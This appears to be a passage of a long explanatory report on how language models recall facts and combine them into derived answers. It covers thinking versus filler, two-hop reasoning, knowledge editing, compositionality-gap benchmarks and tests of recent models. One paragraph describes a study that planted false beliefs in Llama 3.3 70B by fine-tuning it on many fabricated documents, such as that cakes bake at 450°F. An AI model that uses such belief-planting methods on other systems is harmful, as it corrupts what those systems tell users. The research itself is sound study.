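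Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with thinking switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which need only one fact. Thinking improved all three models' results on both sets, but it did not help noticeably more on the questions that needed several steps.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so length mattered. On one of the sets, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it worked as well as real thinking.

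The rest of the benefit comes from related facts the model recalls while thinking. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the remaining list in the prompt. The model then named the right king even with thinking off. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king instead. Across the full question sets, lists of facts also helped considerably more than filler.

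They found that models often list candidate answers while they think, which suggests why thinking might help most with reverse questions, though they did not compare direct and reverse questions. A model that has to name Paterson's band could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and check the bassist of each, just as it can check each option in a multiple-choice question. Nobody seems to have checked whether models do this in WikiProfile.

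If that is how it works, thinking should help least where nothing else a model has learned leads to the right candidate. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports a result that fits. Its models learned to think by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, and this helped them with several kinds of inference from facts they had learned in fine-tuning. But they still had trouble with strict reversal of the invented facts of Berglund and colleagues, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. An invented composer has no real colleagues, country or period that could lead a model to his name. The same may be true of a new employee in a company's directory, if the company has fine-tuned its assistant on that directory.

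### When thinking goes wrong

A model that recalls related facts may also make some up. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, and compared the final answers:

| Facts in the thinking | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

(The figures are the percentage of final answers that were correct.)

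A hard question could make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts containing a false fact were still less likely to end in a correct answer. The researchers estimated that keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions.

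Models' default reasoning isn't necessarily the best for recall, either. Developers train them to reason mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where an answer follows from the steps before it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The models recalled more with the instruction, and further reinforcement learning also improved their recall. Newer models may therefore have a smaller gap because their developers trained them for recall.

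### Models released since then

No published comparison of direct and reverse questions seems to include any model newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which leaves out current ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Calderon and colleagues did not test any of Anthropic's Claude models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models in August 2026 on little-known facts with more than one verified answer. Additional thinking helped some of the leading models considerably, but it could make smaller ones leave out the less familiar answer. The study doesn't appear to compare direct and reverse questions.

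A later model does not necessarily have a smaller gap. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 correctly answered questions about only 57 per cent of the WikiProfile facts in both orders, compared with 62 per cent for the earlier GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running the whole benchmark on a leading model costs about $500, so cost is not much of an obstacle to testing a new model. The benchmark's facts all come from Wikipedia, however, so the result would be weak evidence about an assistant that answers questions on parts catalogues or local officials. The gap could be considerably larger for facts like these, which few people have written about.

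## Can models draw conclusions from facts they have just been taught?

Models can usually draw a conclusion from newly learned facts if they write the facts down before answering. If they have to answer at once, they often do no better than guessing, even when they can recall each fact perfectly. The best evidence comes from tests with invented facts, because models can't have learned the conclusions from text on the internet.

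### One fact and one small step

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models on the simplest derived questions, which need only one stored fact. They took the models from their biography experiments, fine-tuned them on derived questions about some of the people, then tested them on questions about others.

Some models that could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", did poorly when asked for the year alone. The biographies always put the month and day before the year, so the models had learned to produce "1996" after "October 2" but not directly after a question. Similarly, in one version of the data, the employer's name always came before the employer's city. Models trained on it could give the name and then the city, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to give the city first.

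The next questions required the models to apply a rule to the fact. One asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Others asked which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject at university. The researchers had given each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary luckiness score, from 0 (computer science) to 99 (music), which the models had to learn from the training examples. Some models practised only answering immediately, while others also practised writing the relevant fact first, as in "October. Yes."

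| Question | People used in fine-tuning | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than another person? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Studied a luckier subject than another person? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between the two subjects' scores? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

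There are only 12 months, so a model that could apply a rule to the stored month would need very few examples to learn which months are even-numbered. These models saw more than 800 people for each month and still got a quarter of the answers wrong. On questions about subjects, they did barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million training examples.

Writing the fact down helps because of how the model stored it. Training taught the model to produce "October" at the right point in a text about Anya Forger, but the rule about even months needs "October" as its input. Once the model has written the month, it can use it like a supplied fact and apply the rule easily. The remaining errors fit this account. In the 10,000-person test, the model wrote the correct month 91.0 per cent of the time. If it had then applied the rule perfectly, and guessed whenever the month was wrong, it would have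 scored 95.5 per cent, close to the actual 94.2 per cent.

Poor mental arithmetic doesn't explain these failures. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum, without writing out the sum. But when it compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time, although the researchers had checked that it could nearly always give the dates.

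Several other remedies did little. Models that had practised writing the fact first were only 80.3 per cent accurate on the even-month question when they had to skip that step, and 55.0 per cent accurate on the luckier-subject question. Extra training on direct questions made almost no difference, and neither did padding the answer with meaningless words, although such filler improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. Extra computation may help a model recall a fact without helping it apply a rule to that fact.

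### Two facts from separate documents

Answering a two-hop question requires a second stored fact instead of a rule. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of three names, for a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

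For 450 of the sets, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without thinking, to show the models how to combine such facts. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. Every question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason before answering, but otherwise their accuracy was no better than chance. Without that reasoning, Llama and Qwen gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question. Berglund and colleagues had found the same with reversed names.

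### Are the facts stored in the wrong order?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each taking the output of the one below. To answer the question about Russ in a single step, the model must look up Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If it has stored the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves Hay's name after it has passed the layer that holds the birthplace, too late to use it.

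This can't be the whole explanation. If the facts were scattered at random through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama. They trained only the lower layers (0 to 12) on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on the two-hop examples. The correct answers became slightly more probable but remained close to chance. The test was imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts.

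Another experiment added a training penalty that pushed layer 10 to represent the spouse whenever the model read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its accuracy didn't improve.

### Facts in the same document

The models correctly answered some two-hop questions without chain-of-thought reasoning when both facts were in the prompt, even among facts about ten other couples. They also answered some correctly when the two facts had appeared together in one training document, but that result is harder to interpret. If a document says that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, training raises the probability of "Showing" in a text that has already mentioned Russ. The model may have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing without combining the two facts.

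Developers already put unrelated documents together to save computing. This is called *packing*, and it fills each training sequence with several documents instead of leaving part of it empty. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether it also helps models combine facts. They trained three small models on Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then asked the questions without supplying the articles. Accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B was:

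| Articles per training sequence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 67.5% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 77.3% |

Four to six articles per sequence generally worked best. With ten, the models more often made up content when recalling articles. Packing helped only if the model had access to the earlier articles in a sequence while processing later ones, and only if the researchers regrouped the articles for each pass through the data. Keeping the same groups throughout worked worse than not packing at all. Packing also slowed training. With four articles per sequence, one model had to process 2.8 million articles before it stopped improving, compared with 1.6 million without packing.

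These models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well models answer immediately. The researchers also grouped the articles using lists, supplied with the questions, of which articles each question combined. A company preparing its own documents for training doesn't have such a list for its customers' questions.

### When one of the facts is older

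Balesni and colleagues got a more surprising result when they taught Llama only one of the two facts. For example, they taught it that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and then asked who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to recall from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning first.

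The model would have scored about 64 per cent if it had combined the facts perfectly, so it combined them less than a third of the time. But its score was well above chance, even though no text had ever linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky. Models can therefore combine stored facts in a single step, at least sometimes.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge entity, Hay. In their account, when the model looks up Russ's spouse, it represents Hay in a form suited to writing the word "Hay", but to look up Hay's birthplace, it needs the form that results from reading the word. Wang and Sun suggested much the same cause for the reversal curse. But this alone doesn't explain why it helps if the model learned the second fact earlier.

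### Practice with the second fact

A likely answer comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but these used only 95 per cent of the facts. The model learned the other 5 per cent separately and never practised combining them with anything. The researchers then tested new combinations:

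| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | some improvement, late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model's success depended on whether it had used the *second* fact in other two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and traced this to the different roles of its layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts they have had to look up before.

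To check this explanation, the researchers gave only the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, in the form the lower layers would deliver. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions. The looped model in the last column solves the problem by passing the text through the same four layers twice, so it can look up on the second pass any fact it could look up on the first. A looped model trained on real facts in ordinary language scored 79 per cent when only the second fact was unpractised and 66 per cent when both were.

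This would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could use an old second fact but not a new one. Llama was probably trained on many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then say something about it, which would have taught it to use facts about Scala this way. It had no such training for Hay's birthplace. This would also explain why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help, since the upper layers had learned Hay's birthplace only from texts that named Hay.

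Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, reached a similar conclusion with text about people. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of 100,000 people by giving everyone a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch. For one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, in nine mixtures of formats. The other group had only ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies were also in that group.

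Models trained on ordinary biographies alone correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but almost none of the two-hop questions. For people in the first group, the best mixture raised accuracy to 76 per cent on two-hop questions that had not appeared in fine-tuning. Statements that named the friend did not help on their own, but statements that left the name out, as the test questions did, raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 per cent. For people in the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent with every mixture. Accuracy on three-hop questions remained near zero for both groups.

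Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts, so shortcuts may explain much of the 76 per cent. Their models had fewer than a billion weights. The researchers leave open whether related facts that happen to appear near each other in long documents could provide the same practice. For large models trained on internet text, this seems quite possible for facts about well-known people and much less likely for facts about a company's newest product.

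### Changing a fact the model already knows

When a new fact replaces an old one, the model also has to revise conclusions that depended on the old one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these further changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For instance, if Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his league and country of residence also change, but his mother is still the same person.

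"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested three methods of *knowledge editing*, which adjust a model's weights to replace a single fact. Its questions checked whether an edited model met six requirements. The model should draw logical consequences from the new fact, combine it with other facts in two ways, and apply it when a question uses another name for the same person. It should also keep other correct answers to the same question, such as a person's existing siblings when it learns of a new one, and leave unrelated facts unchanged. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question and test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

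Even so, average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent. The models had little trouble with other names, but GPT-2 drew only 27 to 39 per cent of the logical consequences, depending on the method. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, with averages of 78 to 90 per cent for GPT-3. These models are now old, and the errors are more informative than the scores. In a sample of failures with one of the editing methods, the edited model kept giving the old consequence only 20 to 27 per cent of the time. More often, it gave some other wrong answer or none. An auditor who looks only for outdated answers would therefore miss most of the failures.

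Ordinary training on the new fact has the same weakness. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained a one-billion-weight Llama model on the edits from Cohen and colleagues' test. Accuracy rose from 11.6 to 76.0 per cent on questions whose answer appeared in the new text, but fell from 9.2 to 7.8 per cent on questions whose answer did not. Putting the fact in the prompt raised accuracy on the latter questions to only 22.4 per cent, partly because such a small model often lacked the other facts it needed.

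A fairer test used invented people with links to well-known places and things. In one text, Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., and the question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. A small Qwen model scored 8.0 per cent on such questions before it saw the texts, 12.0 per cent after training on them, and 63.1 per cent with the text in its prompt. It could answer about 90 per cent of the simpler questions, such as what currency the U.S. uses.

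Liu and colleagues' own method, PropMEND, trains a second network to adjust each weight update so that the model learns a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Again, the ability to draw conclusions hardly extended beyond what had been practised. PropMEND scored 64.0 per cent on the kinds of question it had practised, but 17.7 per cent when both the entities and the relations were new to it. A much larger version raised the first score to 98.5 per cent but left the second almost unchanged, at 17.8 per cent.

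Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Believe It or Not*. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 varied documents per fact, including imitation news articles and textbooks. The false temperature then appeared in code the model wrote for a smart oven and affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, mostly failed on the same tests. The variety of the documents seems to have mattered, since training on paraphrases of one description generalized less well.

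The model may not have derived the consequences itself, because the training text may have stated conclusions close to those in the test. Each set of documents came from a long description of a world in which the false fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The distinction may not matter to a company that can predict which conclusions its customers will ask for.

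### An assistant trained on new prices

Suppose a company raises its basic plan from €25 to €30 a month and fine-tunes its assistant on the new price list. When a customer asks what the plan costs for a year, the assistant may not answer €360, even if it can state the new monthly price. If old help pages in its training data listed the plan at "€300 a year", the assistant has stored that total as a separate fact, and training on the new monthly price does not correct it. The assistant is much more likely to get the total right if it first writes that the plan now costs €30 a month.

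A model may not even recall the monthly price reliably. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete that sentence almost every time. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, one copy was right 0.0 per cent of the time and the other 97.7 per cent. The copies differed only in their earlier training on other capitals. The first had seen these only as statements, while the second had seen them in five forms, including questions and commands, but not the form used in this test. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the first copy. Even the second copy was right only 16.5 per cent of the time on "X's capital is", which resembled none of its five forms. Commercial assistants have seen far more kinds of question than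 either copy, so they should rarely fail as completely as the first copy did.

Researchers have studied rules, such as discounts and refund conditions, less than facts. Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini 1.5 Flash an invented procedure for transforming formulas, then tested it on combinations of the procedure's rules that the examples had not covered. In these preliminary experiments, the model did better with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few examples. The team found the same with simple logical arguments, in which the model had to draw a conclusion from two statements about nonsense words.

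Lookup is therefore the better default for prices and rules too, and the assistant should write out the relevant ones before it gives a figure. If the company has to fine-tune, it should use varied documents that also state the most common consequences, such as yearly totals and the price after a discount. Testing only the new monthly price would show whether the assistant had learned the price list, but not whether it could quote a customer the right total.

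## Can current models answer derived questions without writing out the steps?

Current models can answer many derived questions about real facts without writing out the steps, but most are far more reliable when they write them out. Without written steps, results are better for real facts than for invented ones, which the models tested by Balesni and colleagues could not combine when both were new. Results also depend on the model, the number of steps and the kind of intermediate fact.

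### The compositionality gap

A model may fail a two-hop question simply because it lacks one of the two facts. To set such failures aside, Press and colleagues introduced the *compositionality gap* in 2023. It counts only the derived questions for which the model can supply every single fact when asked separately:

gap = derived questions answered wrongly ÷ derived questions whose single facts the model knows

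Suppose an assistant gets 200 two-hop questions. It can state both of the facts needed for 160 of them, and it answers 120 of those 160 correctly. Its gap is the 40 it misses divided by 160, or 25 per cent. The 40 questions for which it can't state both facts don't count, even if it answers some of them correctly.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each:

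| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with thinking | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with thinking | 18% |

All of these models are now old. Increasing Llama's size 405-fold cut its gap by less than half, and each increase helped less than the one before. With up to 2,000 tokens of thinking each, OpenAI's o4-mini improved a good deal and DeepSeek's model only somewhat. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of o4-mini's improvement came from thinking, because the company has not published how it built o4-mini or the OpenAI model it was compared with.

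### Right answers that need no combining

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, because every correct answer is counted as a success at combining facts. For example, a model asked which country the director of the film *Parasite* comes from can answer from the title alone, without knowledge of the director, Bong Joon-ho, because he and the film are both South Korean. Sometimes a name in the question contains the answer, as when the question asks which city New York University is in. A model can also guess the most common answer for that type of question.

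Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, make the general point that one accuracy figure cannot separate memorised knowledge from reasoning. Separating them requires more carefully chosen questions. In 2024 a research team excluded every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, along with questions that a model could guess or answer from a partial match.

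On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts successfully about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year (for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain singer was born). The models did much better on such questions when they could write out their reasoning.

The difference may come from practice with the second fact, since Zhang and colleagues found such practice to be essential. Many texts refer to a country indirectly and then mention its capital or language, but far fewer refer to a year as the year of somebody's birth and then mention who won a prize in it. Whatever the cause, a test that used only countries would have made these models appear to have nearly mastered two-hop questions.

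Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, used a different filter. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the one behind "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?". They then dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. The *Parasite* question would fail the first check if Wikidata listed South Korea as the film's country. This filter is easy to apply, but it is weaker than a search of the training text, because two entities can appear together in many articles without being directly linked in Wikidata.

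### Longer chains

In January 2026 a researcher published tests designed to be hard to answer with shortcuts. Most of the questions first require a whole number, such as somebody's age at death or an element's atomic number, and then use that number to look up something unrelated. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of representatives that Colorado has in the US House. Colorado has eight, and element 8 is oxygen. Hardly any text would connect Colorado's representatives with oxygen, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. Longer questions add more steps, such as finding which state was the eighth to join the Union and then finding its motto.

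The models had to answer immediately, and a reply with any words before the answer counted as wrong. To check that the questions were fair, the researcher also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on each fact separately and on the full questions with reasoning allowed. It got 99.7 per cent of the single facts and 96.8 per cent of the full questions right. Its failures without reasoning therefore came almost entirely from having to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

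| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so newer models were not always better.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and 18 per cent on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 per cent. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding the numbers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with small models, meaningless padding made almost no difference, so the ability to use it may come with size or better training.

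The Gemini 3 Pro scores are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the researcher wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. Some runs could still have included reasoning that the service did not report. The researcher estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that this greatly inflated the scores. If Gemini had often used unreported reasoning, it should also have done well on four-hop questions, but it did not.

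Detkov and colleagues tested 15 newer open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, with reasoning switched off. They used 30 kinds of fact and 200 chains of each length, including only chains for which the model knew every fact. In their main results, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered from memory 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions.

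A two-hop question requires one join between facts, and a four-hop question requires three. If the best of these models succeeded at each join 64 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would answer about 26 per cent of four-hop questions (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64). None of the models came near that, so later joins must be harder than the first.

### Why each extra step costs more

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn to answer without writing out the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers grew linearly. Because each hop requires more layers, a model with a fixed number of layers can handle only a limited number of hops.

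The need for so much data fits a further experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their model first memorised the answers to its training questions and only much later began to answer new ones. To find out what had changed, they replaced the model's internal representation of the bridge entity in a two-hop question with one it had formed while processing a different fact about the same entity. If the model represented the entity the same way each time, the swap should not have changed its answer.

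Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. The model evidently had several separate versions of the entity, each tied to the fact that had led to it. The swaps began to work around when the model began to answer new two-hop questions. A model therefore seems to need many different facts that lead to an entity before it can use a single version of that entity for all of them, which would make it harder to derive facts about rarely mentioned people.

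### Adding two facts is easier than chaining them

Adding two recalled numbers also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other, so a model can look up both at once and then add them. The researcher who ran the January tests asked models for sums such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land, again requiring an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 per cent right with filler and 86.7 per cent without. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent right when the prompt contained the question five times and some worked examples, and 64.7 per cent when the question appeared once with no examples.

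Adding one more dependent step eliminated most of this success. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 36.0 per cent and Opus 4.5's to 7.3 per cent. The models can presumably name an element from its atomic number, so the difficulty is in using a total they have just calculated but not written down.

The errors in longer sums were often small. When adding six numbers, with a total typically close to 300, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right answer 75 per cent of the time. For some sums, its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it had skipped a number. Such small errors are hard for a reader to notice, whereas a reader can easily look up an element or a Nobel laureate to check the answer.

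### Does it help if the facts are in the prompt?

Large models do much better when the prompt supplies the facts. Detkov and colleagues put the facts of each chain in the prompt, using invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop ones. Their accuracy fell too as the chains got longer. Kimi got 81 per cent at four hops, 58 per cent at five and 29 per cent at six, while the other two eventually fell to chance.

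The models did best when they could use both the prompt and their memory. With the real names in the prompt, they answered 36 to 71 per cent of the six-hop questions, compared with 4 to 29 per cent with invented names and 2 to 6 per cent from memory alone. This is mildly encouraging for assistants that search, because a retrieved page about real people and places lets the model also use what it already knows about them.

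The format of the supplied facts also matters. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of links among 50 to 60 points with two-letter labels, and asked for a point exactly two links away from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. A point chosen at random would be right about one time in seven. This task is harder than following a chain, because each point has about three neighbours and the model must also rule out any point that a shorter route reaches. But real documents also contain such lists, for instance of which parts fit together, and having the list in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can trace a connection through it.

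Smaller models may fail to combine even two facts. For Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights and nearly all on a trillion tokens of text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, then matched three other people to them, for example by saying that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

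When the text stated the birth year directly, every model found it at least 99 per cent of the time. When the models first had to work out who shared Bob's birth year, only the 8-billion-weight Transformers did noticeably better than guessing, at about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of that advantage. The results changed little when Allen-Zhu tried cities, colleges, other wordings and other model designs. Asking first who shared Bob's birth year would have split the problem into two questions of a kind the models could already answer.

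These were base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants. They were also much smaller than Kimi or DeepSeek, and Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill. So the two sets of results don't conflict, but they suggest that a small model, such as one that runs on a phone, should be tested separately even if a larger one from the same company has passed. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in training, because later training tends to sharpen a model's existing skills rather than add new ones.

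### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is much better than earlier models at answering derived questions without writing out the steps. One tester wrote 24 multi-step questions by hand, told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer on the first token, and confirmed that OpenAI's service reported no thinking in any of the replies. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

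One group of questions shows where Astra's limits are. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a certain city's airport bears, and each version identifies the city less directly than the last:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
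| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of correct replies to a single question, asked 20 or 50 times, so the table is weak evidence of Astra's average on questions of each length. The last three versions can still be compared, because they require the same airport, inventor and element, and only the chain of facts leading to the river gets longer. Astra must know that Einstein was born in Ulm, but its score fell from 62 to 20 per cent when it had to supply that fact itself.

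A larger test supports the same conclusion. On 1,000 lookup questions with chains of up to ten steps, Astra got all of them right and GPT-5.5 got 63 per cent right.

The tester suspects that the improvement comes from a looped design, which also helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but OpenAI attributes it to a more capable model in general. In either case, the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and the open models predict Astra's poorly, and vice versa.

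### When do assistants answer without written steps?

Most leading assistants generate reasoning before they reply, so they usually write out the steps when a user asks a two-hop question on its own, even if those steps are hidden. In several situations, they may not.

A fast or low-effort setting is the clearest case. In the larger test of Astra, the testers set its thinking to "low" and told it to answer from recall. The service reported no thinking in about 71,000 replies. A company that chooses a low setting to save money and tells its assistant to be brief could unintentionally get the same result.

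Asking for a short answer, such as "just give me the number", stops a model from writing out the steps if its reply is the only place it can write them. A model that thinks in a separate hidden text may still work the number out there.

None of these tests measured how often models get derived figures wrong in the middle of a long text, because the models answered one question at a time. Suppose someone asks for a programme note about Uriah Hawthorne, the invented composer, and the assistant writes that his teacher "was 27 when he was born". To get that right, it must recall who the teacher was and both birth dates, then subtract. It may have planned the note's structure without working out this figure, in which case it has to produce "27" without writing out the steps. The sentences before the figure might help a little, as filler does.

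Sentence order could matter. If the note has already said that Hawthorne, born in November 1958, studied under Ilse Varga, born in May 1931, the assistant can read the dates from its own text and only has to subtract. A user who wants a figure in a long document can ask the assistant to state the facts behind it first, which also lets the user check them.

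## Where do computed answers go wrong?

In tests on medicine and tax, computed answers go wrong mostly because the model uses the wrong rule or formula, or puts the wrong facts into the right one. Arithmetic mistakes are usually less common, and an assistant can avoid most of them by running code. But code that applies a wrong rule still returns a wrong figure that looks as exact as a correct one.

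### The stages of a computed answer

To give a computed answer, a model has to interpret the request, get the input facts, choose the rule or formula, do the arithmetic, and state the result with the right unit and rounding. A mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong.

One example is the question "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla was born on 10 July 1856 and died on 7 January 1943. Subtracting the years gives 87, but he died before his birthday that year, so he was 86, and element 86 is radon. The table shows one possible mistake at each stage and the answer that results if the model does everything else correctly.

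| Stage | Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Uses atomic weight instead of atomic number | Rubidium |
| Getting the input facts | Recalls his birth year as 1857, so his age is 85 | Astatine |
| Choosing the rule | Subtracts the years and ignores the birthday, so his age is 87 | Francium |
| Doing the arithmetic | Loses a ten, so his age is 76 | Osmium |
| Stating the result | Gives the age instead of the element | 86 |

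A model that answers "francium" has therefore probably ignored Tesla's birthday when calculating his age. It might instead have calculated the age correctly and matched it to the wrong element. Asking for the age separately helps distinguish these errors. Two errors can also cancel out. A model that uses 1857 as Tesla's birth year and ignores his birthday gets an age of 86 and correctly answers "radon".

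Many texts say that Tesla died at 86, so a model may recall his age at death without calculating it. His age on an arbitrary date, such as 1 March 1900, would be a better test of calculation.

### Medical calculators

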